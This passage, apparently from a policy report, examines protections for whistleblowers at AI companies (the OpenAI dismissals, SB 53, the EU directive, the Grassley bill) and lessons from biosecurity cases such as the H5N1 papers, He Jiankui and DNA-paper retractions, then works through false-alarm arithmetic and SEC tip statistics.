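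To judge the case of the three researchers, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had treated others who talked to METR or used disappearing messages. The House Democrats demanded some of this information when they asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Employers rarely discuss dismissals, so OpenAI's refusal to give details isn't evidence of guilt, but it leaves the public with only one detailed account of events.

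Most of the commentary also comes from people who have taken a side. Koch's article has three authors who help or campaign for AI whistleblowers, one of whom used to work at an AI company. They make a good point that OpenAI fired the three employees two days after its president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But a company planning to hide things from evaluators would have had good reason to wait a few weeks.

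The law can make retaliation easier to prove by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer, which is sensible because the employer holds the evidence. Under California's SB 53, an employee has to show only that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. EU law also puts the burden on the employer once the employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm.

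### The effect on those who remain

Dismissing one employee can discourage many others from reporting. In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 insiders, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report was 63%. If a widely known dismissal halves each person's willingness to speak, the chance falls to 39%. The company doesn't have to intend this. Even a justified dismissal has the same effect if colleagues believe it was retaliation, or if they can't tell which rule the person broke.

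The three former OpenAI employees wrote that communications about their dismissals were making current staff "afraid to speak". Wang argued that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". They have an interest in saying that staff are afraid, and nobody has published a survey that would test the claim. It is still plausible, since people can't avoid breaking a rule they don't know. Fear could also affect authorised work by making staff who are supposed to help METR slower to answer its questions. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to restrict auditors' access.

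Publicity can also make it less risky for people who leave later to speak. Coverage of Kokotajlo's refusal led OpenAI to drop the clause for everyone.

Some people lose a lot even when no one retaliates against them. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any shares would have vested. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic had not compromised safety as far as Coxon had seen, but that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. A law against retaliation would not have helped, because Anthropic did not retaliate. Coxon still held shares in a previous employer, OpenAI, but many junior researchers have no such shares to fall back on.

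### What the law covers

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what people may report and who may receive the report. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Law | Who has protection | Reports of what | Reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
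| EU whistleblower directive (2019), extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | The employer, a public authority or, under certain conditions, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees; a version proposed for the defence bill adds contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

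SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an OpenAI employee had predicted the serious break-in at Hugging Face, they would have found it hard to argue that it would meet this threshold. They might have had to show that the company was breaking another of SB 53's rules, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework.

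The law also covers few people. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects all employees but only when they report violations of the law. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

The EU directive protects a much wider group and also bars retaliation against colleagues or relatives who help. Employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, though people may go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. Someone in San Francisco could send a report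 to Brussels, but might find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

The US has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, while the rules for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the broader standard to workers at AI companies. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

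Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers.

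### Dangers and people outside the law

Most existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, but many of the harms that worry AI researchers are legal. No statute forbids a company from training a model that is hard to monitor, for example. "Right to Warn" criticized this gap in protection in 2024, and it largely remains in the US. Sayidali and colleagues name New York's law as the exception among state laws because it also covers some dangers that break no law. Federal trade secrets law has a similar limit, since it lets people reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official only to report a suspected breach of law.

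Insiders can sometimes report a danger as a different kind of offence. If a company misleads investors about its safety record, for example, an employee might be able to report securities fraud. This route became clearer for Anthropic's staff in November 2026, when its shares began trading, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The route is a clumsy way to report a dangerous model, since the employee has to argue that shareholders are the victims.

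Protection depends just as much on who receives the report. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects someone for taking a concern to a newspaper or an outside safety group. If the three OpenAI researchers had warned Greenblatt of a serious danger, which they don't say they did, probably neither would have protected them for it. Reports to METR would probably be unprotected too, unless a court treats a report to a company's own assessor as an internal one. This gap is significant because outside safety groups often understand the technical problem better than a state attorney general does.

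People outside the companies have even less protection. A doctoral student who suspects a supervisor of building a surveillance tool for a repressive government may not count as an employee in the US, and depends on that supervisor for funding and references. American rules on research misconduct protect people who report fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in federally funded work, but not people who report that a researcher is helping a repressive government. A company can close the account of an academic who tests its commercial model if the testing breaks its terms of service.

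Many AI researchers work abroad on visas tied to their jobs. In the US, someone on the common H-1B visa usually has 60 days after a dismissal to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country. A reinstatement order is unlikely to arrive in that time. Beri and Baker suggest granting foreign whistleblowers special visas and, if there are threats of violence, places in a witness protection programme.

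### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to punish some disclosures. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a new model was designed, and a hostile government might want to steal the model itself. Free Press Journal notes that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position will naturally scrutinize staff who discuss its models over disappearing messages, whatever their motives.

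Leaks can cause misuse as well as expose it. An employee who publishes a weakness in a model's safeguards to prove that the company ignored it also tells attackers where the weakness is.

Confidentiality also makes outside assessment possible. METR needs internal data, and a company will grant access more readily if it trusts the employees who pass the data on. OpenAI wrote that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". If each employee could decide alone what an outsider may see, the company's lawyers would probably insist on releasing as little as possible.

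These arguments justify rules about what people may share and with whom, but not vague rules or lifelong bans on criticism. Even "Right to Warn" accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. The difficult cases concern information that is both secret and alarming. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outsiders. The disagreement is about who decides what is sensitive, and a company could settle much of it in advance by naming someone to answer such questions within a day or two.

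### Reporting channels inside companies

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Earlier that year, insiders had complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require permission before they could talk to regulators, which OpenAI denied. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go to the legal team, which has a clear conflict of interest because it would also defend the company if the matter reached a court or regulator.

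In late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer questions about whether they would do the same. After former Meta employee Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical memoir about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book.

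SB 53 now requires the largest developers to offer their safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the company's response. Employees would at least learn whether anyone had read their report, though the investigators still work for the company.

Publishing a policy doesn't show whether it works. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had made no such commitment when Transformer examined its policy. Koch also says that one AI company, which Koch declined to name, answered an AIWI campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

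The public evidence on whether insiders trust these channels comes mostly from people who fell out with their employers, so it probably understates insiders' trust, but some of it is hard to dismiss. The OpenAI employees who signed "Right to Warn" while working there did so anonymously, even though the company already had a hotline. The two people who warned executives about monitoring received a reply about shipping dates.

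### Help from outside

An insider who distrusts the company can get advice elsewhere. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts whether a concern is well founded, without handing over confidential material. This is especially useful for people who have seen only part of a project. Psst.org, co-founded by the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah, offers an encrypted store where people can leave information and learn whether others have reported something similar. If others have, the report is harder to dismiss and the employee is harder to single out.

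The Government Accountability Project gives whistleblowers legal help, and The Signals Network also offers psychological and some financial support. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. They think distress may also explain why so few people in their own sample (4 of 30) tried to stay anonymous, though anonymous cases are also less likely to become famous. All four succeeded at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified and went to prison.

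Good advice before the first report may therefore protect an employee better than a lawsuit afterwards. A lawyer can tell an employee which recipients the law covers, which documents to leave alone and whether to use a personal phone. But no charity can replace $2 million in shares, and even an employee who wins a case may wait years for the money. Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay rewards.

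## How have biology and genetics handled misuse of their research?

Biologists have argued publicly about the misuse of their work for more than two decades, so their record is the closest test of what AI researchers are now trying to do. They have a definition of dangerous research, journals that screen for it and a government board that advises on hard cases. In genetics, scientists have also learned of troubling work by colleagues, with very different results.

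### A definition and a promise

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news outlets and politicians, killing several people. Biologists began to worry that terrorists could learn from their papers, and that politicians would impose controls if scientists did nothing. In early 2003, 32 journal editors and researchers, most of them American, met and agreed on voluntary guidelines. If an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. Campbell (2005), then the editor of *Nature*, recalls in *Dual-use results and scientific journals* that FBI and CIA representatives attended the meeting and wanted scientists to deal with the problem themselves, and that possible action by Congress "loomed large".

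Almost any biological research could help someone do harm, so guidelines on misuse needed a narrower target. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which in 2007 defined "dual-use research of concern" as work that one can reasonably anticipate will produce something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Two of the board's original members, Imperiale and Casadevall, think that the definition successfully leaves out whole fields, such as cancer research, but that "reasonably anticipated" is too subjective for most scientists and editors to apply (*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, 2018).

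### How journals screen manuscripts

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the unusually thorough system that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) uses to screen manuscripts for its 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of pathogens and toxins on an official US list. The journals also assess manuscripts by hand, using a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief examines the paper and can send it to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. ASM has never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it has published some with an accompanying editorial.

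Most life-science journals have no written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that David Resnik, a bioethicist at a US government health institute, and colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 of these journals, and 155 replied. About 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy, and about 9 (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. If none of the 245 journals that didn't reply had a policy, the share across the whole sample was 3%. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term, and another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

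Patrone, Resnik and Chin got similar answers in 2011 from 127 editors, who were responsible for about 292 journals. Harris (2016), a security researcher who reviewed the survey for a US National Academies committee, reports that 11 of the editors said their journal had a written policy. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to develop one. Yet nearly three quarters of the editors agreed that they were responsible for considering biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third thought national security might require some kind of censorship.

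None of the 127 had ever refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. A letter by Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, describes a rare exception at another journal, whose editor rejected two papers after failing to resolve concerns with their authors. One of them later appeared elsewhere. Biology journals thus have the same weakness as AI conferences, since a rejected author can submit to another venue.

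### Why so few flags?

The published counts, most of them from Rappert (2014), *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, are tiny.

| Organisation | Period | Papers or proposals received | Singled out for dual-use concerns | Refused for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals | Sample from after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
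| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

The Wellcome Trust turned down both of the later proposals, but it did so because of their scientific quality. The Nature group flagged about one submission in 2,600. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged about one main-track paper in 160 for inappropriate applications, a much broader category.

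When journal editors flag few papers for dual-use concerns, it could mean that there is little dangerous research or that editors are missing it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* concludes that nobody can tell which, because no one collects figures across journals on how many papers editors reject or modify over such concerns.

ASM's own numbers are hard to reconcile. Campbell reported that by mid-2005 its editors had reviewed more than 500 manuscripts involving officially listed agents and withheld none. In 2017 ASM told the National Academy of Sciences that 0.04% of submissions each year mentioned agents covered by the US dual-use policy. At that rate, ASM would have to receive 1.25 million submissions to get 500 such manuscripts. The 2017 figure is based on a shorter list of agents, which may explain part of the difference.

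Some evidence suggests that biologists overlook the problem. British researchers ran seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008, and Harris reports that very few had thought about the dual-use implications of their own work. But people who look harder don't necessarily find more danger. Holtcamp describes two reviews by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one, an initial screening of 3,444 progress reports flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations, or about 12, as potentially in a more worrying category. After a closer look, they decided none of these had produced anything someone could readily use to harm the public.

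Some misuse is also impossible to foresee. In 1943 the botany student Arthur Galston published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. No sensible screening system would have stopped it, but military researchers used the findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 papers of 2011 show what can happen when a concern does reach the right people. H5N1 is a dangerous bird flu that rarely spreads between humans. Two teams found that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government helped fund both teams.

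When US officials learned of the manuscripts, they asked the NSABB for advice. Its members had security clearance, so they could consider secret information that journal editors never see. In December 2011 all 23 voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Researchers with a legitimate need could receive the details separately.

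The board had no power to enforce its advice, but the journals and the researchers agreed to follow it. *Science*'s one condition was that the US government produce a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists. Soon afterwards, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, voluntarily paused such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted until early 2013.

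The plan for sharing the details never materialised. Ken Berns, an NSABB member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to get them to the people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". A US agency could hardly decide alone who might read a Dutch laboratory's work or a paper in a British journal.

In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva called for full publication. Almost everyone there was an influenza researcher, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). The US government then asked the NSABB to consider revised manuscripts. Its members learned that redacted papers would fall under export controls and that selective sharing wasn't feasible, so they had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them. In March they unanimously supported publishing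 Kawaoka's paper and supported publishing Fouchier's by a split vote.

Classifying the research was no easier. Under a US policy from 1985, the results of fundamental research should be either open or classified. The teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories, and the US could not classify Dutch research. The Dutch government did have some control. It made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the manuscript to the American journal, and it granted the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that the final decision to publish the modified papers lay with the journals' editors. Both papers appeared in 2012.

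This may have been the right outcome. The board had received more information and decided that the viruses were less dangerous than they had first seemed. Officials also feared that withholding results would undermine a recent agreement between countries to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. But without a safe way to share the details, the board would have been under pressure to favor publication even if its original assessment had been right.

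Harris also points out that everyone involved in such decisions has a conflict of interest. Researchers need publications, editors value openness, and funders may not want to restrict work they paid for. The NSABB depends on NIH for money and staff, and NIH sponsors much of the research in question. An independent board would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would still need members who understand the experiments, many of whom will have worked in the field.

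Journals can redact a paper if its authors cooperate. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the toxin without its genetic sequence. Later work showed that an available antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all. The alarm was false, and withholding the sequence had made it harder for other scientists to discover this.

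### Moving the check earlier

By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the researchers may have described the results at conferences or sent them to colleagues. In March 2012, the US government therefore required its agencies to review research before and during funding. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. If the researchers couldn't produce an acceptable plan to reduce the risk, the agency could ask them to redact their publications, or it could classify the work or end the funding. A companion policy later gave universities a role too.

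This gives reviewers a power that journal editors lack, because a team that loses its grant may be unable to continue. But the policy left out research without federal support. It also relied on a list of agents, an approach Imperiale and Casadevall compare to searching only under a lamppost. Few experts anticipated the danger of the Zika virus, for example.

Canada requires every institution working with pathogens or toxins to assess dual-use risks, whoever funds the research, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites an international index in which only 1% of countries had adequate review of especially dangerous pathogen research.

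A broader American policy from 2024 never took effect as planned because an executive order superseded it. Zhang (2026) found in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* that the replacement was still under development in late July 2026.

Preprints have weakened the check before publication. Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya (2020), in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*, observe that preprints get no biosecurity scrutiny, though they concede that most journals don't always look carefully either. Screening preprints with a language model might help, but so far its flags are too inconsistent to rely on.

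### The scientists who knew about He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. He said he aimed to make them resistant to HIV. Most specialists considered this reckless, because doctors had safer ways to prevent infection and nobody knew what else the editing might have changed. Any changes could also pass to the girls' children.

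Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some had known of the pregnancy. Stephen Quake of Stanford University, who had once supervised He Jiankui, heard about the plan in 2016. Quake later told *The New York Times* that he had called it a terrible idea and, when He Jiankui persisted, urged him to get ethical approval. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed Quake that a woman was pregnant. Quake told another gene-editing expert and asked for advice, without naming He Jiankui. The expert replied that they had assumed this had already happened somewhere.

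Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, heard about the plan in February 2018. Porteus has said he strongly criticised it, told He Jiankui to consult senior scientists in China and assumed the warning had worked. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, Mello objected to the risk to the child and asked not to be "kept in the loop". He remained an adviser to the company until after the births became public.

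Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, was closer to the project. Deem told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. His lawyers later said he had not done human research on the project.

These scientists knew about the project, and most of them recognised the danger. They raised their objections with He Jiankui, but none of them warned the public or is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, since Quake, Porteus and Mello had secure careers in another country and did not depend on him.

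Other reasons are more convincing. He Jiankui had spoken to the scientists in confidence. Some thought they had talked him out of the project, or that a hospital ethics committee had approved it, though Chinese investigators later concluded the approval was forged. It was also unclear whom to tell. American regulators had no authority over a clinic in China, and a foreign scientist might not have known which Chinese office was responsible. Each scientist could also assume that someone closer to the project would deal with it.

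This is why the formula for independent insiders can overestimate the chance that someone will report a project. If everyone believes an ethics committee is in charge, ten people who know about a project may be no more likely to report it than one. Timing also mattered, because a report in 2016 or 2017 might have stopped the project before any embryo reached a patient, but by April 2018 it was too late to prevent the first pregnancy.

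Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, finally exposed the project after finding documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 a WHO expert committee recommended creating a confidential way to report unsafe or unethical gene editing. Such a system would have given the American scientists somewhere to report their concerns.

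### Yves Moreau and the DNA papers

Yves Moreau, an engineer who works on genetics at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, noticed how many papers in genetics journals used DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities, often with police employees among the authors. The Chinese authorities had been collecting DNA on a huge scale in Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs, and the papers could help the police identify people and trace their relatives. People living under such surveillance also probably could not freely refuse to give a sample.

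In March 2021 Moreau complained to *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal. Eight members of its editorial board resigned that year over its handling of the complaint. In February 2024 the journal retracted 18 of the papers Moreau had challenged. Springer Nature also retracted several of the challenged papers it had published. But publishers generally investigated one paper at a time, and many of the results had been public for years.

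The journal retracted the 18 papers because of problems with consent, not because they might help the police. It said that the consent documents did not match the reported research and were not detailed enough to resolve its concerns. An editor can ask for a consent form and check it, whereas an argument about how police might use a method could go on indefinitely. This makes consent a practical basis for a complaint, but it wouldn't help against an equally dangerous paper whose consent documents were in order.

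Companies also came under pressure. Thermo Fisher, an American maker of DNA equipment, said in February 2019 that it would stop selling its human identification technology in Xinjiang. Human rights groups and US politicians had also criticised the company, so the decision can't be credited to Moreau alone. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that the police there were still buying its equipment through Chinese firms. At the start of 2024, news emerged that Thermo Fisher had also stopped such sales in Tibet.

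Moreau could pursue this for years partly because he had a university post in Belgium and did not need the cooperation of the Chinese police. A geneticist inside China would have taken a far greater risk. The campaign also relied on published papers, and the police do not need to publish what they do with a DNA database.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Biology's best tools against misuse depend on physical things that AI research doesn't need. A reviewer can check whether a project uses one of 15 listed agents. Regulators can require laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to register, and suppliers can refuse to ship the pathogens. AI has no comparable list, because the same vision method can count shoppers or track protesters. The closest equivalent would be a list of withdrawn datasets. Training the largest models takes specialised data centres that governments can find, but people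 can adapt an existing open-weight model on far less specialised computers.

Another major difference is who pays for the research. NIH and other public agencies fund much of the research on dangerous pathogens, so they can require a safety plan before it begins. Companies build most leading AI models with their own money. These companies resemble the privately funded laboratories that American dual-use policy has never properly covered, and outsiders could impose similar requirements on them only through a law or a contract. Public funders could still set conditions for university AI research.

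AI developers can restrict access in a way that the flu researchers could not. The NSABB could not find a workable way to share a result with only some scientists, but a company can let people use a model on its servers without giving them its parameters. It can also give selected researchers more access than the public. Developers lose this control once they release a model's weights, so they have to decide beforehand whether to restrict access.

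The lessons of the He Jiankui case apply almost unchanged to AI, because the case concerned how researchers behaved, not how they handled pathogens. AI researchers also hear about colleagues' plans in confidence, and may assume that a company's safety team or a university committee has approved them. A professional society could name a person to receive such concerns and publish how that person will handle them. This would cost little, and a scientist who hears something alarming from a former student would have an option besides reprimanding the student privately or calling a journalist.

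Moreau's approach is useful for AI papers that rely on faces, voices or medical records, because a journal can ask how the researchers obtained consent. It is much less useful for models trained on public text or computer code, since there may be no consent form to check.

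## How many alarms are false, and what do they cost?

When harmful projects are rare, most alarms about them will be false, even if the people raising the alarms are good judges. This follows from arithmetic, and it affects how researchers should treat any single report.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a field has 10,000 projects, of which 10 are harmful, and a check catches 80% of the harmful projects and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It finds 8 harmful projects but also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct.

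Making the check more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 10 harmful projects, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the share of harmless projects it flags from 2% to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 10 false alarms and 8 true ones. The alarms would also be correct more often if harmful projects were more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 projects were harmful, the original check would produce 800 true alarms and 180 false ones. It therefore makes sense to look first where problems are more likely, for example among papers that use a withdrawn dataset.

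A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another person with the same error rates examines the 208 flagged projects without knowing what made the first person suspicious, they will confirm about 6 of the 8 true alarms and only 4 of the 200 false ones. About 62% of the remaining alarms are true, but coverage falls from 80% to 64% because the second person also dismisses some true alarms.

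| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Two independent checks, and both must agree | 6.4 | 4 | 62% |
| Two checks must agree, but half of the first one's mistakes come from a shared prejudice | 6.4 | 102 | 6% |
| Two independent checks, and either is enough | 9.6 | 396 | 2% |

In the third row, the two people share a prejudice, such as distrust of anyone who works with a Chinese university. If that prejudice caused 100 of the 200 false alarms, the second person will repeat all 100, along with 2 of the other 100. The second check then achieves very little, even though the accusation sounds much stronger when two people agree on it.

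Checks that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent than checks by different people on the same evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement on AI. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like a data centre's power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A grudge that leads an engineer to falsely accuse a colleague wouldn't affect a power sensor's readings. But the hardware methods need much more research before they could withstand deliberate evasion.

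### How many real reports hold up?

A person who reports wrongdoing has usually seen something suspicious, whereas a screening check examines everyone. Reports should therefore be right more often than the flags in the example, and figures from company hotlines suggest they are.

ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies that had received 8,095 reports in a year. On average, 39% of a company's reports qualified for protection under whistleblower law. Workplace disputes and mistreatment were the most common subject at about two thirds of the companies. When companies investigated the qualifying reports, they judged an average of 24% probably true.

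The rate is higher in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations wholly or partly correct. NAVEX sells software for handling such reports.

Part of the gap may exist because NAVEX's rate excludes reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If investigators confirm 30 reports out of 100, reject 40 and can't decide about the other 30, this method gives 43%. Counting the undecided reports as false would give 30%.

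A report that investigators reject may still be true. At the Australian companies that took less than three weeks on average to complete an investigation, investigators upheld only 15% of reports, compared with 31% at those that took three to five weeks. The faster group contained only four companies. They may have finished quickly because they received more baseless complaints, but a hurried investigator will also miss evidence.

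The subject of the report makes an even bigger difference. According to NAVEX, investigators confirmed 79% of allegations of insider trading and only 16% of allegations of retaliation. Much of that gap is probably because retaliation is harder to prove, not because more of the complaints are wrong. Trades leave records, but proving retaliation usually means proving why a manager did something. Misuse of research is often hard to prove for the same reason, since the method may be harmless and only the purpose harmful.

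Investigators also confirmed a smaller share of anonymous reports (34%) than of named ones (50%). Anonymous reporters may have weaker evidence, but they are also harder to question. At the median organisation, only 31% of them returned to the reporting system after submitting a report.

Research misconduct is even harder to establish. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by the country's public health agencies, typically receives hundreds of allegations a year and makes around ten findings of misconduct. Many allegations are too vague to investigate or concern research outside its authority. To support a finding, investigators must show that someone fabricated or falsified results, or plagiarised, and did so at least recklessly. A paper can therefore be badly wrong without anyone having committed misconduct.

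### Tips, awards and unrewarded truths

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people whose information leads to large penalties. It made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

The previous year's figures show that few whistleblower tips earn an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips and 48 award recipients. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips, each averaging about 16 a day. Excluding their tips, there was roughly one award recipient for every 300 tips.

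That ratio is a poor measure of how many tips were true. Cases take years, so most awards were probably for tips from earlier years. The SEC also pays only when its own enforcement action brings penalties of more than $1 million, so an accurate tip about a small fraud earns nothing.

In the same year, the SEC refused awards to 275 people. All had applied for a share of the penalties in cases the SEC had already won, so the wrongdoing was real. The SEC refuses people who came forward only after it had asked them about the subject, or whose information its staff did not use, though some applicants' tips may also have had nothing to do with the case. One whistleblower who qualified had explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any from the wrongdoer.

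A tip may be true even if no prosecution follows. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and that it investigated and closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action. An agency may close a matter because it can't prove the offence or has more urgent work. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and that the agency's leaders encouraged staff to open cases that match the leaders' priorities. A change in priorities can change how many tips lead to enforcement, even if the tips are as accurate as before.

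### Do rewards attract weak tips?

By law, an SEC award must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Staff consider how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. They can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, they reduced eight awards for delay. If the largest possible award would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

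Critics worry that rewards encourage people to send in guesses. Paying only for successful tips doesn't remove that incentive, because a tip takes little time to write. Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million award can expect to gain $1,000 on average, which may be worth an hour's work. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025, but only after its staff had spent time on their claims.

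Supporters think the bigger danger is that good witnesses will stay silent. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, an article on the pro-whistleblower site WNN, cites a 2024 report in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that rewards encourage people to come forward. It also quotes advocates who warn that fewer people will report fraud if the SEC keeps refusing awards.

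No such drop appeared in fiscal 2025, when total awards fell from $255 million to about $60 million but the number of tips, complaints and referrals rose by nearly 19%. This is weak evidence against the advocates, because potential whistleblowers may take years to notice that awards have become rarer, and a few very large awards can distort any one year's total.

Money is also rarely the only motive. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their 30 cases and financial ones in 27%, though few of the 30 could have expected a reward. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers in the study they cite were entitled to 15% to 25% of the money recovered, yet their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. But both groups had serious cases, so we can't infer from them how many weak tips a reward would attract.

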